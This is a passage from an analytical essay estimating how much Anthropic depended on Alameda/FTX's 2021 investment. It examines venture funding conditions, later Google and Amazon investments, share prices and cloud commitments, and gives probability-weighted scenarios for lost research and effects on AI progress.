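Anthropic took Alameda's money at a very good time to raise it. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, peaked in November 2021 and had fallen about 23 percent by the end of April 2022, when Anthropic announced the Series B. Bitcoin dropped from a peak of almost $69,000 to less than $40,000 over the same months, which hurt investors whose wealth was in cryptocurrency. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made safe investments more attractive and distant profits less valuable.

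Venture funding fell too. Start-ups around the world raised about $81 billion in the third quarter of 2022, less than half as much as a year earlier. Clark and Peterson, in *Cash Dries Up for VC Newcomers*, report that $329 billion flowed into venture capital in 2021 and 2022 before the funds' wealthy backers pulled back. That figure appears to count money going into the funds, so established firms probably still had plenty to invest after the downturn began, but they had become more careful about spending it.

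On the earlier spending assumptions, Anthropic had about $100 million left at the end of October 2021 without Bankman-Fried's money or the Series B. Allowing six months to raise more, it would have started looking for investors in January 2022 if it was spending $12 million a month, or in September 2022 if it was spending $6 million.

Finding another investor in January 2022 would have been awkward but manageable, since Cohere announced $125 million in funding the following month. By September many investors had become cautious, although Stability AI raised $101 million that October, helped by a hugely popular product. Anthropic had trained Claude by then but had not released it.

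Anthropic could also have started its search in October 2021 instead of waiting until cash ran short. That would have given it the best chance of a very large round, but new investors would still have needed time to study the company, negotiate and send the money. A round that took four months would have closed in February 2022, after technology shares had started falling, and investors might have tried to cut the price or back out.

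### Who declined and who was never asked

The 21 venture capitalists who turned down Anjney Midha's introductions were declining to invest in Anthropic's first round, several months before Alameda's payment. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic* reports that the company cut its target for that round to $100 million. If that is correct, investors put in slightly more than the lower target but only a quarter of the original one.

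On the podcast Latent Space, Midha attributed such refusals to venture capitalists' tendency to stereotype people and assume that a researcher cannot run a company. Amodei, a scientist who had never been a chief executive, would have faced that prejudice in October as well as in the spring. Midha added that it was "so hard for them to get going early on" that Anthropic had to learn to do more with less.

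Midha backed Anthropic when others would not, so a story about investors who failed to understand the company makes him look good. His account also fits early 2021 much better than 2022, when Anthropic had more money than most of its competitors apart from OpenAI and the big technology companies. The description of 20VC's episode *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) does not date that investment, so the episode is not evidence that he would have supplied $300 million of the missing money in 2021.

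Even at a rate of one acceptance in 22, Anthropic could have raised a useful amount. If 60 investment firms had been able to put $50 million each into a young AI company, and they had accepted at that rate, two or three would have invested, giving Anthropic $100 million to $150 million. The true rate in October could have been higher, because the company had made progress since the spring, or lower, because $50 million is much more to risk than a small share of a first round.

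Anthropic's preferences alone probably do not explain the lack of venture firms in the Series A. Jaan Tallinn said the founders did not want such firms to have much influence, but if they met so many venture capitalists through the 22 introductions, they were at least willing to consider their money. Perhaps they looked for firms that would accept unusual terms and found almost none, or they may have turned to sympathetic billionaires only after the venture capitalists said no.

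There is much less evidence about the autumn of 2021. No investor appears to have said publicly that it turned Anthropic down then, or that it offered money and lost out to Bankman-Fried. It is reasonable to say that most of the venture capitalists Anthropic met in early 2021 were unwilling to invest, but it is unknown whether anyone else was willing to pay $500 million that October. Anthropic quite possibly asked hardly anyone.

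Two of Anthropic's existing investors could have afforded the $500 million investment. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt had both joined the Series A, and each was worth well over $10 billion. Anthropic did not name either of them in its Series B announcement. They may have declined to invest again, or they may have had no reason to consider it because Bankman-Fried was supplying most of the round.

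Schmidt's comments suggest that he would not have been an easy replacement for FTX. Kantrowitz's *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that investors at that stage have "essentially no data" and must decide based on the people. Schmidt thought Amodei was a brilliant scientist who would hire others like him. But he also recalls that Amodei promised to lead a very small company, and says he expected it to be an interesting research lab. Someone who wanted to support a small lab would not necessarily have invested $500 million to expand it.

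Amodei's sales pitch may also have made it harder to raise money. He told potential investors that Anthropic had the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost. Kantrowitz reports that GPT-3 had cost tens of millions of dollars, so an investor who took the pitch literally might have wondered why Anthropic needed hundreds of millions. The obvious answer is that future models would be much larger. Bankman-Fried apparently needed little persuading of this, but another investor would have had to believe in scaling as strongly as Amodei did.

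In 2025, Amodei said that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he was optimistic about AI's progress and cared about safety. He also said he had seen enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. A founder with two similar offers would normally choose the investor who worried him less, so this is some evidence that Anthropic had no other offer of that size. The evidence is weak because Bankman-Fried had been convicted of fraud by 2025, which gave Amodei a strong reason to remember being cautious about him.

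Bankman-Fried's willingness to invest $500 million without votes or a board seat may say little about how many other investors were interested, because he may not have cared about having a vote. If he did care, the terms suggest that Anthropic had other options, since a desperate company can rarely get that much money on such terms. Amodei's explanation also suggests that he might have been happy to give votes to a replacement he trusted more, in which case losing Bankman-Fried's money would have mattered less to the company.

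By late 2022 Anthropic seems to have believed that it would need revenue to raise more money. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026), who had recently joined in a junior role at the time, recalls that by November the company was pursuing uses such as automated customer support. As he understood it, the plan was to earn revenue to raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. He warns that he was writing mostly from memory four years later. FTX collapsed that same November, which may have made finding new investors feel more urgent. Still, his account suggests that Anthropic did not expect its next investors to give it hundreds of millions of dollars for research alone.

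### How much others would plausibly have paid

Anthropic could have replaced the full $500 million if a billionaire such as Moskovitz had made an unusually large bet, if a cloud company had wanted its own lab to support, as Microsoft had with OpenAI, or if a large investment firm had invested in language models as Tiger Global did in fusion. None of this was far-fetched in the autumn of 2021, but there is no sign that any such investor was considering it, so Anthropic probably would not have replaced the full amount by the spring of 2022.

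A smaller round is much easier to imagine. Other investors put about $30 million into the Series B even though Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and they would probably have invested at least that much without him. A $100 million round would have been slightly smaller than the Series A, which Anthropic raised when it had even less to show.

Inflection's $225 million is the best guide to the most Anthropic could have raised from other investors. Anthropic had a stronger research record, but Inflection's founders were better connected to investors. Anthropic might have raised a little more than Inflection if it had started looking in October 2021, before the market fell. A reasonable upper estimate is therefore $250 million, assuming no single very rich backer or strategic investor.

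Without Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, Anthropic would plausibly have raised $100 million to $250 million by mid-2022. Outsiders invested about $30 million of that anyway. The remaining $70 million to $220 million would have replaced 14 to 44 percent of Alameda's $500 million, probably at a lower valuation.

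## What the later Google and Amazon investments show

Google bought about a tenth of Anthropic in late 2022, roughly a year after Alameda's payment. By the end of October 2023, Google and Amazon had promised the company more than $6 billion. These deals look like strong evidence that FTX's money was replaceable, since two of the richest companies in the world wanted to invest soon after FTX did.

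But OpenAI released ChatGPT during those two years, and Anthropic built the first version of Claude, so Google and Amazon faced a different choice than investors did in 2021. Anthropic received their money in addition to FTX's. To replace FTX's $500 million, they would have had to invest earlier or more than they did.

### Dates and prices

Most of the prices in this table come from Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, which lists the terms of each series of shares based on Anthropic's corporate charters. These are prices before the ten-for-one stock split. Amazon invested through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

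| Investment | Date | Sum | Price per share | Post-money valuation | Months after October 2021 | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Late 2022, reported February 2023 | $300 million to $400 million | $11.23 | $4.0 billion | 12 to 14 | About 0 |
| Series C, led by Spark Capital | May 2023 | $450 million | $11.23 | $4.6 billion | 19 | 6 |
| Amazon | September 2023 | Up to $4 billion | $20.93 on conversion | Not set | 23 | 10 |
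| Google | October 2023 | Up to $2 billion | $30.00 | $14.6 billion | 24 | 11 |
| Further Series D shares | March 2024 | About $270 million | $27.00 and $30.00 | $18.4 billion | 29 | 16 |
| Amazon | November 2024 | $4 billion more | $50.48 on conversion | Not set | 37 | 24 |

Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), citing Anthropic's prospectus, puts Amazon's conversion prices at about $2.09 and $5.05 after the split, which matches Forge Global's figures.

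### Google paid the same price as FTX

Early reports of Google's investment make it look as if Anthropic had lost value since the Series B. *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) cites a Financial Times report that Google would get roughly 10 percent for $300 million. That would value the company at $3 billion, compared with about $3.7 billion in the Series B. Anthropic already had around 328 million shares, so Google would have needed about 36 million new ones to own a tenth of the company. At $300 million, those shares would have cost about $8.20 each, well below the $11.23 that Alameda paid.

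Forge Global lists no shares sold at close to $8.20. It lists 87.4 million Series B shares, worth $981.5 million at $11.23 each, and names Google's venture arm among the buyers. The $580 million Anthropic announced in April 2022 accounts for only 51.7 million of those shares. The other 35.8 million would have cost about $400 million and made up just under 10 percent of the company.

This fits Bloomberg's *Google Invests Almost $400 Million in ChatGPT Rival Anthropic* (2023), which relied on a person familiar with the deal. Google therefore almost certainly paid about $400 million, at the same price per share as Alameda. The Financial Times seems to have reported the right percentage but too low a sum, perhaps because Google paid in installments.

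Notice.co lists the same number of Series B shares but dates them all to April 2022. Anthropic probably enlarged the series later to make room for Google. Forge Global dates the series to February 3, 2023, the day Google's investment became public. But if Anthropic's charter already allowed for that many shares in April 2022, the company may have spent months trying to sell another $400 million of stock before Google bought it.

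An unchanged price was a good result for Anthropic in late 2022, because the Nasdaq Composite ended that year about a third below its 2021 peak. But Anthropic had trained Claude since Alameda's payment, and that much progress would normally raise a company's price. Either the progress roughly offset the fall in the market, or Bankman-Fried had paid a generous price.

In the spring of 2023, Series C investors also paid $11.23 a share. By then they could try Claude and see how popular ChatGPT had become. Someone who thought that price was too high in late 2021 could have waited a year and a half and paid the same for a much less speculative company. This suggests that an ordinary investor replacing Bankman-Fried in 2021 would have wanted a discount.

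### How much came from investors other than Google

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Google had invested $550 million in Anthropic before it promised another $2 billion in October 2023.

If Google's first purchase was about $400 million, it must have spent another $150 million by then. Forge Global divides the Series C into two batches, one of exactly $150 million, and Google's venture arm invested in the round, so Google probably bought that batch. If so, by May 2023 it had paid Anthropic more than Alameda had, at the same price per share.

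The other batch cost $296 million, which is probably close to what everyone except Google put into the Series C, including Spark Capital and the venture arms of Salesforce and Zoom. That is only slightly more than $250 million, which seems a reasonable upper estimate of what such investors would have supplied by mid-2022. Anthropic may have limited the round to avoid dilution. But if investors other than cloud giants put in only about $300 million after ChatGPT came out, when Claude was already on sale, they probably would not have offered $500 million in 2021.

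### Money promised and money paid

The announced sums were often larger than what Anthropic received at the time. Amazon committed up to $4 billion but paid $1.25 billion at first and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. Google committed $2 billion, of which it paid $500 million at first and agreed to add the rest over time. Together, the two companies promised $6 billion in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic received $1.75 billion immediately, still three and a half times what Alameda had paid.

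It is especially hard to determine how much Google invested. The FTC's total of $2.55 billion includes the full $2 billion Google promised in October 2023, plus an earlier $550 million. Notice.co's December 2024 report lists 66.7 million shares in the series Google bought, worth almost exactly $2 billion at $30.0045 each. Forge Global's more recent page lists only 35 million, worth $1.05 billion. Anthropic probably authorized enough shares in its charter to cover Google's full promise, and Google then invested about half of that amount through those shares.

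The same money can also appear in two announcements. The $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon (Anthropic, 2026). Some promises also come with conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's later money depends on how much computing capacity becomes available.

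From 2025 on, Anthropic could also raise billions of dollars from financial investors. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, joined a $13 billion round in September 2025 at a $183 billion valuation (GIC, 2025). In February 2026, it helped lead a $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation (GIC, 2026).

By the public offering in November 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Google bought another $10 billion of shares alongside the offering. The final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent. Anthropic then sold 147 million more shares to the banks running the offering, which diluted the stakes to about 14.5 and 13.3 percent.

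Amazon could eventually own much more of Anthropic. Converting all its remaining notes would have raised its stake to 23.6 percent at the time of the offering, but a contractual cap on its ownership limits how many it can convert at once (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, 2026).

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion. Alameda's $500 million was less than half a percent of that. This small share doesn't show that the FTX money was unimportant, because Anthropic raised nearly all of the $141 billion after it had become a leading AI company, and a small sum can matter a great deal when a company has few other options.

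### Would Google have replaced FTX?

Of the later investments, Google's first is the strongest evidence that Anthropic could have done without Bankman-Fried. Google invested four-fifths as much as Alameda had, at the same price, around the time FTX collapsed.

Google's reported talks with Cohere were one sign that cloud companies were interested in language-model labs before ChatGPT. According to Mollman, Microsoft also quietly put another $2 billion into OpenAI in 2021, the same year Alameda paid Anthropic. Microsoft was already close to OpenAI, so its investment doesn't prove that a cloud company would have backed a new lab. But a deal with Google or Amazon in 2021 or early 2022 was at least possible.

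The main weakness in this argument is that Anthropic got both Google's money and FTX's. By the end of 2022 it had raised about $1.1 billion, including both investments. If Google had invested the same $400 million without Bankman-Fried, and nothing else had changed, Anthropic would have raised about $555 million, or about half as much.

To fill the gap, Google would have had to pay about $950 million instead of $400 million. It could have afforded $950 million, and it promised Anthropic twice that less than a year later. But at $11.23 a share, Google would have owned about 23 percent of Anthropic instead of 10 percent, and a lower price would have made the stake even larger. The founders might not have wanted one of their main competitors to own so much of the company, even without voting rights.

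Google could also have replaced part of the money by investing sooner. If Anthropic had been short of cash in early 2022, it would have had much more reason to approach cloud companies, though nobody knows how Google would have responded. Google was willing to invest about a year after Alameda did, so it may have been willing somewhat earlier, but this is much weaker evidence that it would have invested in October 2021 than in the summer of 2022.

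### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT may have prompted the later investments. If Amazon invested in September 2023 because ChatGPT had convinced it that chatbots would be a huge business, its investment is weak evidence about whether it would have supported Anthropic in 2021.

This problem is least serious for Google's first investment. The Financial Times dated it only to "late 2022," so Google may have signed before ChatGPT came out on November 30 or up to a month afterwards. Companies usually need more than a few weeks to negotiate a $400 million investment, so the talks probably began before ChatGPT's release. Google also had less to learn from ChatGPT than most investors did. Its researchers had invented the transformer and built their own chatbots, so they already knew the technology worked, although ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to use it.

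Anthropic's share price stayed at $11.23 through the Series C, even after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic may have agreed on that price with investors months before it announced the round, since Notice.co gives a closing date of March 30. Many venture firms also thought ChatGPT had left Anthropic behind, so its release may have hurt Anthropic even as it increased interest in the AI industry.

The price then nearly tripled by October. Anthropic had by that time released Claude and a second version of it, and its revenue was growing quickly. Notice.co estimates that revenue reached $150 million in 2023, fifteen times the 2022 figure. Microsoft's close partnership with OpenAI had also given other cloud companies a reason to find a leading lab of their own. A month after Amazon's commitment, Google agreed to pay $30 a share, 43 percent more than Amazon's conversion price. Google may not have wanted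 Amazon to become Anthropic's only important partner, or Amazon may have earned a discount by promising twice as much money.

Anthropic's share price alone isn't enough to separate these causes. But all of them were much stronger in late 2023 than in 2021, so Amazon's investment and Google's second one are weak evidence that either company would have replaced FTX's money when FTX invested.

### What the earlier money had built

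Google and Amazon may also have been investing in progress that FTX's money had helped pay for. Their later investments therefore don't prove that either company would have funded the earlier work.

Part of the dependence is easy to estimate for Google's first investment. Anthropic had between $530 million and $605 million in cash when FTX collapsed, on the spending assumptions used earlier, mostly thanks to Bankman-Fried. At $11.23 a share, the company was worth about $3.7 billion before Google's money, so the cash was about 15 percent of its value. Google was paying mainly for the founders, their staff, the newly trained Claude and the chance that they would build something better.

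Most of that could have existed without FTX. The founders and their reputation certainly would have, and the other investors' money could in principle have paid for training Claude. Anthropic would then have come to Google with nearly the same research but almost no cash, and Google could have demanded better terms. Anthropic might also have spent less and had less to show.

The 2023 deals, made when Anthropic was hiring quickly and selling a product, depended more on FTX's money. But by then Anthropic had other large sources of money. Alameda had supplied about a third of the roughly $1.55 billion that Anthropic raised through May 2023. Each new round reduced Anthropic's reliance on the original $500 million, even if that money had helped it reach the round.

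The later investments shouldn't count as independent evidence. Investors look at who has already invested, how much money a company has and what it has built. Google's support made Anthropic a safer investment for Spark, and support from both made it safer for Amazon. If Google had decided against investing in 2022, several later investors might have done the same.

Other AI start-ups are a better test of whether Anthropic needed so much money early on. Inflection, which had raised $225 million before ChatGPT, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. Cohere, which had raised about $165 million in its two main earlier rounds, raised $270 million the same month. So a language-model lab could attract large investments after ChatGPT without having raised $700 million in its first two rounds.

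Without FTX's money, Anthropic would probably still have attracted investment from Google and Amazon if it had survived until 2023 with a strong team and a working model. That is less certain for investments as large as Amazon's. Amazon wanted a lab that could compete with OpenAI, and it had several to choose from. It may have chosen Anthropic because Anthropic had by then raised far more than Cohere, or because its founding team had experience building GPT-3.

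### What the cloud companies wanted in return

Bankman-Fried apparently wanted little besides shares, whereas Google and Amazon also wanted Anthropic as a customer and, later, as a supplier of AI models they could resell.

Reports differ on the cloud terms of Google's first deal with Anthropic. Communications Today's *Google invests $300 million in artificial intelligence startup Anthropic* cites the Financial Times as saying that Anthropic had to buy computing from Google. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, calls the cloud contract exclusive. Bloomberg's source said the deal did not require Anthropic to spend the invested money on Google's cloud.

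The first and last of these reports can both be true if Anthropic signed a separate cloud contract and could pay for it with any money it had. The claim of exclusivity is harder to believe, because Anthropic had been an Amazon customer since 2021 and made Amazon its main cloud provider in September 2023. In November 2024 it also made Amazon its main partner for training models and agreed to use Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips for future models.

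The FTC found that the cloud partnerships required AI labs to spend a large portion of the money they received on the investor's services. The FTC's staff call this "circular spending." Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab, which must spend $600 million of it on computing from the investor. If providing that computing costs the cloud company $350 million, it makes a profit of $250 million, so its $1 billion of shares cost it $750 million overall.

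A cloud company can therefore afford to pay more for the same stake than a venture fund would. The arrangement may cost the lab little if it would have rented the same computers anyway, but it becomes expensive if another cloud company lowers its prices or develops better chips.

Moving to another provider can also be hard because software written for one kind of chip may not work on another. Nvidia's widely used CUDA software, for instance, works only on Nvidia chips. The FTC also found that some partnerships gave cloud companies the right to be consulted about certain decisions, access to confidential technical and financial information, or a role in designing chips with the lab. Its staff combined or anonymized much of the evidence, so it is often unclear which of these rights Google or Amazon had over Anthropic. The staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

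Anthropic's commitments have since grown much larger. Lichtenberg reports that it must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Together, that is about four and a half times the $51 billion the two companies have invested. Anthropic needs a lot of computing anyway, so most of this spending is not simply something it agreed to in exchange for investment. But it would be in serious trouble if its sales fell while it still owed the money.

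Cloud companies are also an important sales channel. Sales through their online marketplaces made up 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 47 percent in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The cloud companies keep a fee on each sale and can see what Anthropic charges, while also selling their own AI models.

Google and Amazon did, however, accept terms on formal control much like Bankman-Fried's. Together they own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but neither has votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives a founder-owned company 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

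A replacement for FTX would therefore not necessarily have demanded a board seat. A cloud company would more likely have required Anthropic to commit to using its computers, at a time when Anthropic had less bargaining power than in 2023. That commitment might have made it harder for Anthropic to work with both Google and Amazon and make them compete for its business.

### Investigations and a possible forced sale

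Taking money from competitors also drew regulators' attention. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened and closed formal investigations into both partnerships in 2024. It decided that Amazon's deal did not qualify for a merger investigation because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. It let Google's deal go ahead because it did not believe Google had gained "material influence" over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that counts as a merger under UK law.

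The Google decision supports the view that Anthropic took the money without giving up its independence. The Amazon decision is much weaker evidence for this, because it was based on the size of the businesses, not on how much influence Amazon had. Material influence is also a legal test, and a supplier can have a lot of practical power over a company without meeting it.

After winning a case against Google for illegally monopolizing internet search, the US Justice Department asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. Court documents from early 2025 showed that Google owned roughly 14 percent of Anthropic, according to Allocations, a company that sells services to investment funds.

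Anthropic opposed the idea, telling the court in early 2025 that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to raise money, which would hurt one of Google's competitors in AI. The Justice Department dropped the demand that March.

If Anthropic's argument is right, other buyers could not easily have replaced Google, even during an investment boom. This is plausible for a quick sale. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, so Google's 14 percent stake was worth about $8.6 billion, more than six times what the FTX estate had received for its shares. But Anthropic had an interest in keeping a rich partner and avoiding a sudden fall in its share price. In September 2025 it raised $13 billion in a single round, so investors probably could have bought Google's stake given enough time.

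### What the demand for FTX's shares adds

The estate sold its shares for $30.0045 each, the same price Google had agreed to pay in October 2023. Judging by Anthropic's own share sales, the estate's entire profit came from the rise in price between the Series C and the Google deal about five months later. The buyers in 2024 were accepting a price that Google had already agreed to pay, which was much easier than valuing Anthropic in 2021.

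Unlike Google and Amazon, most of the estate's buyers were financial investors with no computing to sell. They also accepted shares without votes. By 2024, Anthropic could therefore have raised large sums without committing to a particular cloud company. It raised only about $270 million from its own sales of Series D shares in March 2024, a fifth of what the estate raised that spring, so investors evidently wanted more shares than Anthropic was selling.

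Some buyers might have paid more than $30 a share. Notice.co's estimates, based on trading in private shares and other data, put the price at about $37 in the second quarter of 2024 and $43 in the third. But mutual funds run by Fidelity and ARK Invest still valued their shares at around $30 in the third quarter.

The money paid for FTX's stake went to creditors, and the buyers decided almost two and a half years after Alameda did, when they knew about ChatGPT, Claude and the support of Google and Amazon. Even so, only one of them, the Abu Dhabi investor ATIC, spent as much as Alameda had. Most spent far less, though the estate may have limited how much they could buy. An investor willing to put $500 million into Anthropic was still unusual in 2024.

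## How much a delay or a smaller round would have mattered

Without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would probably have raised part of the $500 million from somebody else and waited a year or more for the rest. How much that would have hurt the company depends on how long its other money would have lasted. Even a serious setback for Anthropic could have been a minor one for AI as a whole.

### From late money to lost work

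Without FTX, Anthropic's funding could have followed one of three scenarios. In the "smaller round," another investor pays $150 million in October 2021, near the middle of the range that others could plausibly have added. In "Google's date," no large sum arrives until Google invests, about 14 months later. In "Series C date," Anthropic waits about 19 months, until the round that Spark Capital led in May 2023.

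The probabilities below are illustrative. No data lie behind them, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| | Smaller round | Google's date | Series C date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Wait for new money | None | 14 months | 19 months |
| Work lost at $12 million a month | None | 3 months | 8 months |

Weighting each wait by its probability gives the expected wait:

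0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 19 = 8 months

Anthropic would have kept working while it waited, though. At $12 million a month, the middle rate in the earlier spending example, the $130 million it had from other investors would have lasted about 11 months. A 14-month wait therefore costs three months of work, and a 19-month wait costs eight. Slowing down early would not change this much. To stretch $130 million over 14 months, Anthropic would have had to spend about $9.3 million a month, and it would still have done only about 11 months' worth of work by the end. In the smaller round, the extra $150 million would have lasted until the autumn of 2023, so no work is lost. The expected loss is:

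0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.5 months

### Which assumption drives the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The percentages are for the smaller round, Google's date and the Series C date, in that order.

| Assumptions | Expected wait | Expected work lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20, spending $12 million a month | 8.0 months | 2.5 months |
| 80 / 12 / 8 | 3.2 months | 1.0 month |
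| 20 / 48 / 32 | 12.8 months | 4.0 months |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 7.0 months | 1.5 months |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 9.5 months | 4.0 months |
| 50 / 30 / 20, spending $6 million a month | 8.0 months | None |
| 50 / 30 / 20, spending $20 million a month | 8.0 months | 4.8 months |

How long Anthropic would have waited for money depends mostly on whether someone else would have invested a substantial sum in 2021. Whether the wait would have ended with Google's investment or the Series C matters much less, because both came more than a year later.

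How much work Anthropic would have lost depends mostly on how fast it was spending. At $6 million a month, it could have waited for the Series C without running out of money, and FTX's investment would have given it more security but no extra research. People who agree on every probability in the table could therefore still disagree about whether the delay would have been zero or several months.

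A company also can't safely run out of cash while it waits for an investor. If Anthropic had kept $30 million in the bank while spending $12 million a month, the expected loss would have risen from 2.5 months to about four.

### Why the dates could be wrong

Google's investment and the Series C came after Anthropic had raised $500 million from Bankman-Fried and could take its time raising more. If it had been short of money, it would have started looking sooner. If Google had invested after ten months instead of 14, the money would have arrived before Anthropic ran out, and the expected loss would fall to 1.6 months.

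The estimate of lost work could also be too low, because both sets of investors were paying for what Anthropic had built by the time they invested. If Google had waited three extra months to see the same progress before investing, the lost work would have doubled from three months to six. The Series C date is even less certain, because without Google's earlier support, the other investors in that round would have been considering a weaker company with no large backer.

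An average delay in months also cannot include the possibility that Anthropic would have failed or sold itself to a bigger company. Someone who gives that a 10 percent chance should state it separately, because no length of delay is equivalent to the company disappearing.

Some of the $500 million would never have arrived, even late, because the later investments came on top of it. Without the money from Bankman-Fried and his two colleagues, and with everything else unchanged, Anthropic would have raised about $1 billion by May 2023 instead of $1.55 billion. If it had spent $12 million a month until the end of March 2023 and then followed its plan to spend $1 billion over 18 months, the money would have lasted until about May 2024. Amazon made its first payment well before then. So Anthropic could have kept operating through 2023 without the missing money, provided the later investors came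 on schedule, but it would have found such an expensive plan harder to adopt.

### The effect on Anthropic

The other investors' money would probably have covered training the first Claude, especially if Anthropic trained it in early 2022 rather than that summer. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports the earlier date.

The work that followed was more vulnerable to a delay or a smaller round. A three-month delay would have moved Claude's release from March to June 2023, and an eight-month delay would have moved it to November. But a company running out of cash has a strong reason to start selling what it has, so with less money Anthropic might instead have released Claude earlier, after less testing.

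The effect on Anthropic's place among the leading labs is harder to judge. Claude came out about three and a half months after ChatGPT, so a three-month delay would have nearly doubled the gap. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

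According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI and pulled ahead only in late 2025, with an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, so it could probably have survived falling another three months behind. An eight-month delay would have been more dangerous, because Amazon chose Anthropic in September 2023. If Claude had still been unreleased that month, Amazon might have picked one of the other labs.

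The loss of independence could have lasted longer than the delay. Without the shares sold to Bankman-Fried's group and his two colleagues, Anthropic would have had about 279 million shares when Google invested. Google's $400 million would have bought 11 percent of the company at the share price it actually paid, but 20 percent at half that price. Anthropic could not easily have taken back that extra tenth of the company, though it could have made up three months of research by hiring more people later.

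### The effect on AI progress

If Anthropic had fallen behind, OpenAI, Google and others would have carried on. For example, if Anthropic had been on course to reach a new capability in month 22 and its closest rival in month 24, an eight-month setback would have moved Anthropic to month 30, but the capability would still have arrived in month 24, only two months late. If the rival had been on course to get there first, the setback would not have delayed the capability at all.

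OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic until late 2025, so by this measure a slower Anthropic would not have postponed most of the major advances of those years. The example leaves out what labs learn from each other's research and the pressure they put on each other.

Another way to estimate the effect is to treat research as a common pool. Suppose Anthropic did 10 percent of the world's leading research on language models in 2022, a high estimate for such a small company. Losing 2.5 months of that work would have set the field back a quarter of a month, or about a week. Some of the people Anthropic could not afford to hire would have worked for its competitors instead. If they had made up half of the loss, the delay would have been about four days.

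Holden Karnofsky made a similar point about recruitment in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He argued that if Anthropic announced a slowdown, rivals who cared little about the risks would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work on frontier AI. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has strong personal reasons to believe that its withdrawal would achieve little. The argument also fits 2025 better than 2022, when Anthropic was small and some of its researchers might have gone back to universities or charities.

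### Whether Anthropic sped up its rivals

These calculations assume that OpenAI and Google would have moved at the same speed without a well-funded Anthropic, but there is good evidence that at least once OpenAI would not have.

OpenAI had been working on chat tools during 2022 and at one point considered releasing one with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November, it heard rumors that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees to get a competing product out as fast as possible, and ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. Daily Sabah attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter. If they are right, the rumors brought ChatGPT's release forward by three to four months, and keeping Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from the public did not prevent a race once competitors knew it existed.

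FTX's part in this depends on whether Anthropic would have had a chatbot by November 2022 without the money. On the assumptions above, it usually would have, because its other cash would have outlasted Claude's training, unless it had expected a very long wait and cut its spending from the start. Making $130 million last 19 months would have meant working at 57 percent of the original pace, so Claude would have been ready around February 2023. If that case has the 20 percent probability given in the table, FTX's money brought ChatGPT forward by about three weeks in expectation. If Anthropic had been desperate for money, it might instead have started selling Claude in the autumn of 2022 and set off the rush itself.

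Releasing a product earlier is also different from inventing the technology earlier. In an online exchange in 2023, a critic of Anthropic guessed that its existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly by hurrying ChatGPT and GPT-4. The critic expected the effect to grow as earlier products attracted money and talent, which would speed up research. Someone replied that research continued regardless of when ChatGPT came out, and that GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much on its own. Later hype would also have delayed attention from governments. And if some product was eventually going to set off an investment boom, starting the boom three months earlier should bring later developments forward by no more than three months.

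The last point is strong and makes three to four months a reasonable upper limit for the effect of hurrying ChatGPT. But Anthropic kept competing after 2022. The online comment *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that the company's presence still pushes OpenAI to release models less carefully, which speeds up AI "at least a little." It puts more weight on Anthropic's founding and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI, neither of which depended on FTX.

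In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of the criticism, conceding that being ahead "also accelerates the field." The admission is credible because it does not help his company. He believes the benefits are larger, since a leading lab can get others to copy its safety practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a delay in 2022 would have weakened that influence as well as the pressure to race.

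### How six weeks can become three days

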